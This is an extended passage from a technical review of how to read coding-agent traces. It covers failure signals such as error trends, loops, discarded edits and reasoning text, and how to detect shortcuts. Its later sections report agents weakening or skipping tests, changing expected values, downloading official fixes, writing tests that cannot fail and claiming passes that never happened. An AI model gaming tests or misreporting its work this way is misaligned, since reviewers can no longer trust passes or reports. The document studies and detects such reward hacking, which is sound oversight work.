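The trend in errors over the run was a better predictor, with an effect of 0.43 after controlling for length, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62 on the same assumption. Successful and failed runs had similar error rates until the middle of the run. In the final third, the rate dropped sharply in successful runs and stayed high in failed ones. This difference can help a reviewer looking at finished runs, but it appears too late for a program that has to stop bad runs early.

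One failed run in the post is an example of a flat trend. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent 56 steps on a Django task, and its last 15 actions repeated a cycle of edit, run and error with nearly identical code each time. The agent wrote "The changes look good" in four steps while the error persisted.

These results are very tentative. The behavioural findings come mainly from runs of SWE-agent with older models, although the headline figure covers the whole leaderboard. The comparisons don't hold the task fixed. Thakur describes the effect sizes as exploratory and says the keyword-based error detection both misses errors and flags text that isn't an error. Noisy detection weakens the measured relation, so the true effect of the error count may be stronger than −0.14.

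Most of the signals also failed to transfer. Thakur checked seven combinations of model and scaffold, and only a measure of vocabulary kept its direction in all of them. Under OpenHands, the error trend, repeated visits to files and hedging language were all inconsistent or close to zero. Thakur attributes this to OpenHands agents writing less free-form reasoning. That could explain the hedging result, but it doesn't obviously explain the error trend, which depends on what the tools return. A keyword rule that suits one scaffold's output but not another's could also make the error trend inconsistent. A team should check the error trend on its own traces before using it.

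Another dataset also shows many errors in successful runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured error rates at each type of step in 2,000 SWE-agent runs. At editing steps, the rate was 36.8% in successful runs and 48.6% in failed ones.

*DeployBench* appears to contradict this at first, because its failed runs averaged 13.0 failed commands (2,346 across 181 runs) and its 74 successful runs averaged 6.3. But Gemini-3.1-Pro alone produced 1,748 of the 2,809 failed commands across all runs, and the shell tool had stopped waiting for most of those.

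The paper also reports that agents put more effort into repeated attempts to install and build software in failed runs. Installing made up 5.1% of the commands in failed runs and 3.6% in successful ones, counting each part of a chained command separately. For building, the shares were 3.9% and 3.4%. Inspecting the machine made up a smaller share of commands in failed runs, 7.2% compared with 9.9%. An agent that tries one package version after another without checking what the machine has could produce this pattern. The differences are small, though, and the shares include first attempts, so they are only indirect evidence of repetition.

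*DeployBench* measures more directly how the agent responded to a failed command. In successful runs, the agent read logs or changed its approach after 52.9% of failed commands, compared with 36.3% in failed runs. It waited or retried without meaningful change after 41.0% in successful runs and 56.9% in failed runs. Timeouts affect this comparison too. Gemini-3.1-Pro contributed 1,294 of the 1,525 cases labelled as loops, and only 22% of failed commands from the other four models combined got that label.

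### Do failed runs contain more loops?

On coding tasks they do, but successful runs contain plenty as well. Cho and colleagues counted a loop whenever an agent returned to an earlier kind of action, for example from editing back to searching. This is a very broad definition, and on website and computer-use tasks the relation reverses:

| Dataset | Type of task | Loops per failed run | Loops per successful run | AUROC |
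|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 54.8 | 25.3 | 0.67 |
| SWE-smith | Coding | 60.7 | 43.6 | 0.65 |
| tau2-bench, airline | Customer service | 21.5 | 17.1 | 0.66 |
| tau2-bench, retail | Customer service | 21.0 | 20.3 | 0.54 |
| AgentNet | Computer use | 21.0 | 28.1 | 0.31 |
| WebArena | Websites | 6.4 | 9.9 | 0.29 |

An AUROC of 0.29 means that successful runs usually have more loops than failed ones. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because agents need to go back and forth to explore websites. Ranking these runs for review by loop count, with the most loops first, would tend to put failures near the end of the queue.

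Even on coding tasks, the number of loops may add little to run length as a predictor of failure. On the SWE-agent data, length alone reached an AUROC of 0.66, almost the same as the number of loops. The share of a run that consists of cycles is a better measure because it doesn't automatically grow with length. At one threshold on that share, Cho and colleagues' rule caught 38.9% of failures with a precision of 95.6%. The precision is high partly because about five in six of these runs failed. The figures imply that the rule also flagged roughly 9% of the successful runs. At the same rates, fewer than one in five flagged runs would be failures for an agent that fails one time in twenty.

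A looser version of the rule caught 95.5% of failures, but it flagged about 94% of all runs. Its precision was 85.9%, only 1.02 times the base rate.

In simulated environments, repetition is a stronger sign of failure. The agent in *Stop Going in Circles* repeated itself in 44 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and failed 30 of those 44. In two other sets of 100 tasks, it repeated itself in 64 and 51 tasks, and failed 61 and 44 of them. Repeated steps made up 48% to 88% of all steps in the failed attempts. The step totals suggest that failed attempts in the first two sets ran until a limit of 100 steps, giving them many chances to repeat steps. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where an agent has to open a mechanical puzzle, success rates fell as loops became more common (r = −0.69). That correlation compares groups of attempts, so it doesn't measure how well a loop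 identifies a single failed attempt.

Some agents get out of a loop. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two different agents that each took 32 steps on the same task in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One read the code first, went through a series of failed patches and then got a passing test. The other edited the code in its first step and alternated between patches and runtime errors until the run ended. A loop detector would flag both runs, although only the first agent got out of its loop.

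Many failed runs contain no obvious loop. When Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two groups by behaviour, 44% were stuck in editing loops and averaged 99 steps. The other 56% averaged 29 steps, and nearly all ended in a normal submission. Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did after the point from which they never recovered, and found that repeating the same approach was the main behaviour in only 15% of failed runs. In another 24%, the agent kept trying different repairs for the wrong problem. The calls in those runs may differ enough that none of the three rules flags them.

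### Errors that the agent fixes

An error that the agent later fixes can be a good sign, because it shows that the agent ran something that could fail and then acted on the result. An agent that never runs its code will have few errors in its trace. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error messages were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

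The real gap between successful and failed runs is probably smaller than 92% versus 37%. For failed runs, the study counted only responses before the point of no recovery, which half of these runs had reached by about step 12. Successful runs have no such point, so the agent had the whole run to respond.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied individual errors in 1,259 runs of agents that use desktop applications and websites. These errors included mistakes that no tool would report, such as typing into the wrong field. Agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help, typically within two or three steps. Among runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they fixed every error, 18.0% of those where they fixed some and 20.6% of those where they fixed none.

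Runs in which the agent fixed some errors thus did no better than runs in which it fixed none. One reason may be that a run needs at least two errors to fall into the "some" group, so runs in that group tend to be more troubled. Fixing errors may also contribute less to success than the 60.0% suggests, because completing a task often requires removing the errors in its way. This matters little for a reviewer, because in these data an unfixed error still marks a run as worth opening.

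*LiveClawBench* measures recovery as the share of errors after which the agent changed the input or switched to another tool. This distinguishes an attempted fix from a repeat of the same call, but it doesn't show whether the fix worked. In the converter run, the agent moves from the test tool to the editor after the failures at steps 8 and 10, so both failures count as recovered even though `test_yen` keeps failing.

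Other summaries take the outcome into account. The simplest is the number of errors unresolved at the end of the run. To compute it, a program groups calls by tool and target and checks whether the last call in each group failed. Counting errors in each third of the run captures the trend that Thakur found, and the longest repeated cycle shows whether the agent was stuck at any point. The table compares the converter run with a second invented run, in which the agent has trouble installing a package, fixes two failing tests and finishes with everything passing.

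| Summary | Converter run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 6 | 6 |
| Errors by third of the run | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Unresolved at the end | 1 | 0 |
| Longest repeated cycle | 6 steps | None |

Both runs have the same total, but on every other row the first run looks more in need of review. Each summary has limits. Comparing thirds of a run is not very informative when the run has only six or seven steps. An error can count as unresolved even though the agent found another way, for instance by installing a package with a different tool after the first one failed. An error can also stop counting as unresolved without being fixed, as in the earlier date parser example, where the agent made the failing test pass by changing its expected value.

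## Abandoned approaches and the order of reading, editing and testing

An abandoned approach is work that an agent began but did not carry into the submitted result. For example, an agent whose test keeps failing may undo its edits, delete a file it wrote earlier, or switch to another plan. Someone who reads only the final code change can't see this work, because the change shows only the difference between the first and last version of each file.

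### Finding discarded work in a trace

To find edits that the agent later undid, a program needs the state of the code after every step. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) recorded it during the run, using software between the agent and the model that saved the current patch before passing on each request. For runs that have already finished, a program can repeat the agent's edits in order on the original files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) did this for runs on SWE-bench Verified and reproduced the submitted patch exactly in 96.7% of them. Edits made through shell commands are a likely cause of the mismatches, since the program repeated only the calls to editing tools.

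With these versions, a program can compute how much of the agent's work survived:

$$\text{survival share} = \frac{\text{lines the agent wrote that remain in the final patch}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}}$$

Suppose an agent writes 12 lines in `cart.py`, restores the file with `git checkout`, and then writes and submits 4 lines in `tax.py`. Its survival share is 4/16, or 0.25. Some editing tools replace a whole function at once, so the program should count only lines that differ from the previous version.

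Files that the agent creates and later deletes are easy to find, but most of them are probably not abandoned approaches. Agents often write a temporary script to reproduce a bug and remove it before submitting. A deleted file is more interesting if other code imported it.

A replaced plan is the hardest to detect because it may appear only in the agent's messages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, approximate it from the agent's actions. They label each action as localisation (finding the fault), patching or validation, and merge consecutive actions with the same label. The label depends on what came before, so running a Python script counts as localisation before the first edit and as validation after it. When a run goes from validation back to localisation, the agent may have changed its plan, or it may be looking for one more place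 to apply the same plan.

### A new approach or another version of the old one

A run can have a low survival share because the agent abandoned one idea for another, or because it kept adjusting the same idea. Suppose a shop's totals are off by a cent. One agent changes how `cart.py` rounds, sees the test fail, restores the file and stores all prices as whole cents instead. Another agent rounds to three digits, then to four, then rounds up, always on the same line. Both agents discard most of what they write.

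*Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) defines this distinction for a model that reads traces. It counts as normal iteration if the agent admits a problem and then tries a different approach, but the problem counts as unresolved if the agent tries variants of the same approach over several cycles. In one run, the agent had to recover database records from a log file. It noted at four steps that the file was missing, and it named the alternative of working with the five remaining records. Then it ran another integrity check on the same database, and the run failed.

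A rule that takes less work is to compare each new edit with the one the agent has just discarded. If both change the same function and share most of their text, the new edit is probably a variation. If the new edit changes a different file, it is probably a switch. The rule will misjudge an agent that has a new idea about the same function, or that applies the same mistaken idea somewhere else.

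Switching approaches does not by itself show that a run is going well. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to correct how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. The agent rewrote the right part of the right file twice. Its next two edits failed because they searched for text that its earlier edits had changed. It then edited an unrelated file and submitted that change. The simple rule would correctly report a switch, but the agent had been closer to a solution before switching.

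Nor does it mean much that an agent never changed course. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had an agent answer each of 100 questions ten times and measured how similar the model's internal states were across the repeats. Where they were similar early on, the lengths of the runs varied less. But the questions that the agent consistently got wrong looked about as settled as those it got right. (This measure needs repeated runs and access to the model's internals, so a reviewer can't compute it from a trace.)

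### Correct fixes that agents discard

The worst case for a reviewer is an agent that finds a correct fix and then abandons it. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the agent they examined on django-15098 did this. The task needs a two-line change, and none of their 19 agents solved it.

Kim and colleagues document a similar case in more detail. In django-15277, a text field with no maximum length still gets a check on its length, and the fix is to add the check only when a maximum exists. An agent using Qwen3-32B made this change at step 34, and that version passed all the benchmark's tests when Kim and colleagues later ran them. At step 48 the agent made the change again, but it replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line that set another property of the field. The patch it finally submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

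Kim and colleagues studied 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them (10.6%), an earlier edit resembled the reference fix and a later one overwrote or spoiled it. The resemblance was often loose. Only five of the earlier edits were identical to the reference, and another 25 were close to it. The five identical edits all passed the tests. Kim and colleagues class a further 266 runs (29.1%) as thrashing, which they describe as three or more edits to the right file with none surviving. But the rule in their appendix counts the edits and measures their resemblance to the reference without checking whether they survived, so the 29.1% is not a reliable count of reverted work.

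Cim and colleagues ran the hidden tests on every distinct version of the code that an agent produced. The table covers runs that reached a correct patch at some point:

| Model and benchmark | First edit already correct | Patch stayed correct | Agent broke it, then repaired it | Agent broke it and left it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 82% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 66% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
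| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 70% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, SWE-bench Pro | 38% | 79% | 17% | 4% |

In every row, agents that broke a correct patch repaired it more often than not. Revision is also common in runs that go well. With Laguna-XS.2 on the multilingual tasks, more than half of the runs that reached a correct patch took more than one edit to do so. A rule that flagged every run with a rewritten edit would therefore flag many good runs.

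The evidence that abandoned approaches predict failure is limited. Kim and colleagues classified only failures, and Cim and colleagues' table covers only runs that were correct at some point, so neither study shows how often runs with discarded edits fail compared with runs without them.

The nearest substitute is backtracking. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 SWE-bench runs by 126 model-scaffold pairings. Less backtracking and fewer repeat visits were associated with success in at least 88% of the pairings, which is unusually consistent for a trace signal. This differs from Thakur's blog post, where repeat visits to files had little association with success under OpenHands. Thakur checked only seven pairings and counted repeat visits with no change in between, which may explain the difference.

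Ma and colleagues compare each agent's successes and failures across different tasks. Liu and colleagues found more returns to earlier actions in failed runs, but also more changes of strategy on harder tasks. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the relation between these behaviors and failure, just as it does for run length. Liu and colleagues also tested a program that monitored SWE-agent as it worked, warned it about problems such as repetition, and sometimes rolled back its last steps. On the tasks where such problems kept recurring, resolution rates rose by 11.9% on average. This suggests that some of these patterns contribute to failure, but the program changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of abandoned approaches.

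For now, discarded work is more useful for showing reviewers where to look than for scoring runs. If an earlier version of the code passed a test that the final version fails, or that nobody has run on the final version, the reviewer should compare the two versions. The trace already contains many of the test results needed to spot these cases, because agents usually run some tests as they work. Running the project's tests on every saved version would be more thorough, but Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after each relevant edit can multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

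### Reading before editing

A careful programmer usually reads the code before changing it and tests the change afterwards. Mehtiyev and Assunção checked whether agents that work this way succeed more often. For each of their 19 agents, they compared the share of tasks solved with three measures of how it worked:

| Measure | Correlation with share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Step at which the agent first edits code | 0.68 |
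| Share of the first ten steps spent editing | −0.78 |
| Share of all steps spent on validation | 0.50 |

SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks. Sonar, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, made its first edit after about nine steps and solved 79%.

These correlations are large, but each is calculated from 19 points, one per agent. They show that agents with careful habits tend to perform better, but not that an agent's runs with early edits are worse than its other runs. If one agent always made its first edit at step 1 and solved a quarter of its tasks, and another always made its first edit at step 9 and solved three quarters, the correlation across the two agents would be perfect. But the step of the first edit wouldn't help predict which of either agent's runs failed, because it would be the same in every run.

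The real agents come fairly close to this. On average, Claude 3 Opus started with an edit, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5, whether the task needed a small patch or a large one. Mehtiyev and Assunção nevertheless suggest that a monitor could flag runs that start editing too early. Such a monitor would flag nearly every run from some agents and hardly any from others, so a flag would mostly indicate which agent the team is using. An individual run may still start editing earlier or later than is usual for its agent, but the study doesn't test whether that matters.

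The number of agents is also small. Even if all 19 were independent, a measured correlation of 0.50 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.78. They aren't independent, because the four weakest all used SWE-agent with older models, so a habit those four share would look like a cause of failure even if it wasn't one.

Thakur compared runs within a model in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* and at first found a clear benefit from searching the code before editing it:

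| Model (all in SWE-agent) | Solved when searching first | Solved when editing first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

When Thakur compared tasks of similar difficulty within the same model, the advantage of searching first shrank from 12 to 13 percentage points to between 1 and 3, and sometimes editing first did better. The advantage shrank because the agents had searched first more often on easy tasks. Thakur also argues that good agents search first because they are capable, but the table can't support that, since every row holds the model fixed.

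A reviewer with no other information about difficulty could still use the order of work as a rough substitute. With Claude 3.5, 72% of the runs that edited first failed, compared with 60% of those that searched first. The difference is small, and the signal may stop working when the team changes models.

### Testing after editing

A high share of steps spent on validation can also be a result of success. Cim and colleagues found that agents keep working long after they have solved the task. In successful runs, the median share of steps after the first correct patch was between 35% and 60% in their main settings, and agents spent about half or more of those steps on verification. An agent that solves the task early therefore adds validation steps at the end, while one still looking for the fix may spend the same steps on edits. Validation also isn't necessary for success. Trae with the Doubao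 model spent 0.1% of its steps on validation and solved 78% of the tasks.

A high share of validation steps can also come from the wrong kind of validation. In the invented date parser run from earlier, the agent edited a test's expected value to make it pass. By Mehtiyev and Assunção's symbols, 4 of the run's 10 steps count as validation, slightly above the highest average for any of their agents (39.3%). Liu and colleagues' rules make the run look even better, because they label changes to test files after the first patch as validation. The run then appears as an orderly sequence of localisation, patching and validation. A program that computes either measure should count edits to tests separately.

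Whether the agent tested its last edit is a more specific question, and the answer can differ between runs of one agent. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that work on software through its visual interface, recorded whether the agent checked the software's behaviour after its final substantive edit:

| Type of task | Success with a final check | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 45.8% | 5.7% |
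| DevOps | 68.1% | 5.9% |
| Mobile | 83.7% | 10.6% |
| Games | 16.6% | 12.8% |

Three of the four gaps are very large, but only seven of the web runs and nine of the DevOps runs had no final check. The comparison also mixes models and tasks. The study's definition of success partly depends on validation during the run, which could favour agents that check their work. On web and DevOps tasks, however, the gap is at least as large when only the patch has to be correct.

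On ordinary coding tasks the relation is less clear. Ma and colleagues tested the rule that a test should follow a code change. Runs that followed the rule succeeded more often in some of their pairings but less often in a substantial share. One possible reason is that agents skip the test when the fix is obvious. In an example from Liu and colleagues, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 read the code, made one edit, thought about edge cases and submitted a correct patch without running any tests. The same scaffold with Devstral also solved the task, but it needed several edits, repeated one that had failed and ran its reproduction script.

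Thakur also reports that failed runs contain more edits in a row with no test between them, a pattern that remained after checks for confounding. The post gives no effect size.

A team should therefore check whether these relations are positive or negative for its own agent before adding them to a score. An untested last edit is worth showing to the reviewer in any case. The trace then contains no evidence that the submitted version works, so the reviewer knows to run the tests.

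### What the agent writes about its own work

Many scaffolds also record the agent's reasoning, where the agent sometimes states that something is wrong. Pandya and colleagues look for runs in which the agent names a conflict and then goes ahead without resolving it, a pattern they call strained coherence. The agent can resolve a conflict by gathering information that would settle it, arguing for one side, or changing its plan. An agent that declares success without checking doesn't fit the pattern, because it hasn't acknowledged a conflict.

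In one example, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, and the task stated that nothing influences the variable U. The agent's analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the task, then reversed the arrows without asking whether its analysis had gone wrong. The output now satisfied the stated rule, but the run failed. Cases like this overlap with shortcuts, since the agent removes the visible sign of a problem without fixing it.

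Pandya and colleagues gave the definition to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had it read 44 runs of a Qwen model in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 2. They compared its flags with simpler signals:

| Signal | Runs flagged | Failed, if flagged | Failed, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained coherence | 16 | 94% | 46% |
| Many words such as "but", "wait" and "however" | 21 | 90% | 39% |
| Low score from a general coherence judge | 38 | 68% | 33% |
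| Long run | 21 | 76% | 52% |
| Many tool errors | 13 | 77% | 58% |

The difference for strained coherence is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and it remains when the three runs that supplied examples for the judge's instructions are excluded.

But counting words works about as well. The gap between flagged and unflagged runs is 51 percentage points for the word count and 47 for the model. Pandya and colleagues object that the word count flags more runs, so they also compare the model's 16 flagged runs with the 16 runs that had the highest word counts. Fifteen of the model's runs failed, as did 14 of those with the highest counts. Ten runs were on both lists, and all ten failed. The model's main advantage is that it quotes the conflict and the action that followed, so a reviewer can go to that step and judge it. Reviewers need to do this because nobody has checked the flags against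 human judgement, and some may mark something other than strained coherence.

The result was much weaker with a second model, Gemma. Of 12 flagged runs, 9 failed (75%), compared with 17 of 31 unflagged runs (55%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Pandya and colleagues blame the weaker result largely on 13 Gemma runs that contain no recorded reasoning and therefore can't be flagged, but those runs seem to explain only a small part of it. Eight of them failed, so excluding them leaves 9 failures in 18 unflagged runs (50%). The gap grows from 20 points to 25, still far short of the 47 points in the first result. The judge's instructions were developed on Qwen's runs and may suit them better, or the first result may have been partly luck.

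Sparse reasoning is a problem in the Qwen data as well. In the third of runs with the least recorded reasoning, flagged runs failed less often than unflagged ones, by 31 points. In each of the other two thirds, flagged runs failed more often, by 40 points. All three gaps are smaller than the overall gap of 47 points, so part of the overall gap comes from the amount of reasoning. Agents that wrote more were probably flagged more often and failed more often.

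The judge flagged 15 of the 28 failed runs and one of the 16 successful ones, so 94% of flagged runs were failures. That figure depends on the sample's high failure rate, 28 of 44 runs. If an agent failed one time in twenty and the judge flagged failures and successes at the same rates, about three in ten flagged runs would be failures, though this estimate rests on a single false alarm. The first flag typically appeared when 84% of the run was over, which doesn't matter for reviewing finished runs but would limit a program meant to stop bad runs early.

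#### Vocabulary

Thakur's strongest signal, vocabulary richness, also comes from the agent's reasoning. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. An agent that keeps finding new files and functions has new things to mention, while a stuck agent repeats itself. The stuck Django run described earlier had 127 different words in 2,195, a ratio of 0.06. Among 2,904 SWE-agent runs, the quarter with the lowest ratios succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the quarter with the highest.

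Much of that difference is an artefact of length, because failed runs tend to be longer and the ratio of different words to total words falls as a run gets longer. Suppose an agent writes 50 words per step, of which 10 are new and 40 come from a stock of 100 common words. After 5 steps it has used 150 different words out of 250, a ratio of 0.6. After 20 steps it has used 300 out of 1,000, a ratio of 0.3, although it is still finding new things at the same rate.

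After Thakur controlled for length, the effect dropped from 0.89 to 0.59 standard deviations, or from an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.66 on the same bell-curve assumption as before. It is still stronger than the error trend in the same data, but hard tasks may produce repetitive reasoning whether or not the agent solves them. Across Thakur's seven pairings of model and scaffold, the effects ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, both in OpenHands. Thakur doesn't say whether these figures are adjusted for length. A team can avoid most of the length artefact by averaging the ratio over every stretch of, say, 200 words.

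The amount of reasoning in a trace is a poor substitute for its content. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which displays traces as graphs, reports that agents sometimes run complicated commands after a brief thought and write at length before trivial ones. Some scaffolds and models record little or no reasoning. A program should mark their runs as having no text to analyse, because otherwise they get the same clean result as runs in which the judge found no conflict.

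## Edits to tests and checks as signs of shortcuts

The signals so far may predict whether a run failed, while edits to tests bear on whether a reviewer can trust a pass. In the date parser run, for example, the tests pass only after the agent changes an expected value, so the pass alone doesn't show that the code works.

A check for such edits can therefore flag a run that passes everything. It helps most with these runs because a reviewer already has a reason to open a run with failing tests, while a passing run with few errors and no loops would rank near the bottom of a queue built on the earlier signals.

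### What a program can check

Most of the checks compare the files that the agent received with the files it left behind:

| Sign | What the program looks for | Honest work that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted assertions | Assertions in an existing test that are missing or different at the end of the run | Removing the test of a feature that the task removes |
| Altered expected outputs | A new value in an otherwise unchanged assertion, or a change to a file of stored results | Updating a value that the task changes |
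| Skip markers | New `skip`, `xfail` or `expectedFailure` markers on existing tests | Skipping a test that can't run on one operating system |
| Changed test configuration | Edits to `conftest.py`, `pytest.ini` or similar files, or settings that change which tests run | Making the test output more detailed |
| Values copied from tests | Inputs or expected outputs from visible tests that appear as constants in the new code | Using constants that the task description gives |
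| Unsupported success claims | A final message that reports passing tests, with no passing run in the trace | A passing run whose output the log cut off |

A check for edited files has to compare the final files with the files as the agent found them. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for shortcuts in runs by a small coding model of the same name, which Microsoft Research trained by rewarding it for passing tests. On tasks from Sphinx, a documentation generator, about 200 of 220 submitted changes contained identical edits to `setup.py` and `tox.ini`. The agent had made none of these edits, which were already in the prepared environment. A rule that compared the final files with the last commit would have flagged nearly every Sphinx run.

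A reviewer could find several of these signs in the final code change alone. The trace also shows commands that changed settings outside the repository, test edits that the agent later undid, and the order of events. A test that fails, is edited, and then passes deserves more attention than a new test added with the fix.

A reviewer can check the effect of a test edit by restoring the original test files and running them on the agent's final code. If they pass, the code didn't need the edit to pass, although a weakened test may still let a later bug through. If they fail, either the agent hid a fault or the task required behaviour that the old tests forbid, and someone has to read the edit to find out which.

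Simple comparisons can detect shortcuts very well. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three turns to solve each programming problem. It could edit the test file in one version of the task but only its solution in the other. A language model then judged whether the final files showed a shortcut. A basic classifier using 15 features of the code's structure reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.988 when the tests were editable, but only 0.500, no better than chance, when they weren't. Adding seven features that check whether the tests' inputs and outputs appear in the solution raised the second figure to 0.973. A program that looks for shortcuts therefore needs to compare the tests with their earlier version and the new code with the tests.

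These AUROCs probably overstate how well the classifier would do in everyday work. The prompt told the model to pass "by any means necessary", so its shortcuts were probably less subtle than usual. The judge also saw the structural information the classifier used, so the two were likely to agree.

Other shortcuts neither change the tests nor copy from them. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which a test required one compressed output to be shorter than another. The agent's code cut the end off the compressed data, which satisfied the test but left a corrupt file. They also found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs broke some requirement of the task, though that figure includes both shortcuts and honest oversights.

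### Claims that the tests passed

To check a success claim, a program needs to find the claim in the agent's final message and then find a test run that supports it, preferably one after the last edit. Exit codes can mislead here too, since piping the output can hide a failure. In a FrogNano run on the task django-14122, a piped test command returned zero even though `pytest` wasn't installed. The program should look for the test runner's summary of how many tests passed.

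Kim and colleagues record unsupported claims separately from reward hacking, since a claim can't change an automated score. If the evidence of a test run is cut off, they mark the case as unclear. They also record tests that cannot fail separately from reward hacking. In one scikit-learn run, the agent tested that every threshold was at most 1 or at least 0, which is true of any number. It should have used "and". This may have been an honest mistake, but unsupported claims and tests that cannot fail both matter to a reviewer, who reads the agent's message and may rely on it.

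Confident language by itself is a weak predictor of success. Kim and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, in 1,415 groups that contained both. Confident closing statements appeared in 65.1% of the failed runs and were only 7.0 percentage points more common in the successful ones. Testing after the last edit was 8.1 points more common in successful runs, so it isn't a strong predictor either.

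### Attempted and effective tampering

The *FrogNano* checklist has 17 codes, of which only 11 can lead to a verdict of reward hacking:

| Role | What the codes cover |
|---|---|
| Can support a verdict (11) | **Tests:** weakening a test that the benchmark will replace; weakening any other existing test; submitting only test changes; adding a skip marker; tampering with how tests run. **Hidden answers:** requesting the official fix over the network; obtaining the fix's content; obtaining the hidden tests' content; searching for the issue's number to find them. **Code:** a special case for the reported example; a broad exception handler that silences the error |
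| Only selects runs for a closer look (3) | Any download from a code-hosting site; commands that search the project's history; a submitted file that the hidden tests also change |
| Reporting problems (2) | Unsupported success claims; tests that cannot fail |
| Diagnostic (1) | An empty submission |

The three filters are broad, and honest work often triggers them. Programmers read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared, and an agent can legitimately do the same. Reading the history is a shortcut only if the agent reads a commit that contains the fix and was made after the task's starting point. A submitted file often overlaps with the hidden tests because the agent added a regression test where the project's developers later added theirs.

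For each code, Kim and colleagues ask whether the behaviour was present and whether it was effective, meaning it could plausibly have changed the score. The benchmark's hidden tests overwrite some files, so weakening a test in one of those files is present but ineffective. If the agent weakens a test in any other file, the edit survives and may hide damage to existing features. Few teams have a second set of tests that overwrites the first, so almost any weakened test in an ordinary codebase could be effective.

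Simple rules first searched the commands, edits and claims in 2,499 runs and selected 546. Three language models with access to the reference fix then judged these runs by majority vote. They confirmed 31 cases, giving the rules a precision of 5.7%. Weakening a test that the benchmark would replace was the most common confirmed attempt. The study doesn't report how many shortcuts the rules missed among the other 1,953 runs.

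The paper gives inconsistent rates for the attempts. Thirty-one of 2,499 runs is 1.2%, but the main text gives 2.5% and a chart gives 3.07%. The paper also says that no attempt took effect, but its worked example is a "confirmed effective" case. That example is the django-14122 run discussed earlier, in which the agent downloaded the official fix from GitHub, submitted nearly identical code and passed. The agent changed only one source file, so a rule that flags test edits would miss the run, but one that flags network requests would catch it.

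Copying a fix and tampering with tests also have different relations to success in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba. An automated review labelled suspicious behaviour in training runs by the team's Qwen-Turbo model, which passed 59.99% of the time overall:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Passed, if present |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
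| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |

Tampering is associated with failure here, perhaps because agents tamper mostly when they are stuck or because the environment stops their edits from counting. All four correlations are weak, between −0.113 and 0.054, and the labels mark behaviour that could lead to a shortcut rather than proven cheating.

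A team that tunes its own rules should count failed attempts as shortcuts too. In 15,200 of Jiang and colleagues' runs with editable tests, the judge found 2,478 shortcut attempts, but only 333 passed the visible tests while failing the hidden ones. When the researchers trained the simple classifier with only those 333 labelled as shortcuts, its AUROC for detecting attempts was 0.246, far worse than chance. The training data labelled the failed attempts as honest, so the classifier learned to give many of them low scores.

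### Counting every edit or only harmful ones

A shortcut can succeed without doing harm, since an agent can edit a test to get a pass and still submit a correct solution. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, shows how much the choice of definition matters. In the study, eight frontier models attempted nine programming problems with faulty checkers, most of which rejected some correct answers. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions, with or without a written policy against shortcuts and with or without a tool for reporting problems to a human (the "escalation channel").

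Gomez counted a run as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed either of the two test files at all. A language model looked for hard-coding in the final code. To detect changed files, the program compared a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, from before and after the run. Separate validators then checked whether each solution was correct, without relying on the faulty checkers. The table covers the runs with edited test files, out of 360 runs per condition:

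| Condition | Edited test files | Correct solution | Wrong solution recorded as a pass | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy nor tool | 35 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Reporting tool only | 22 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Written policy only | 23 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 15 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
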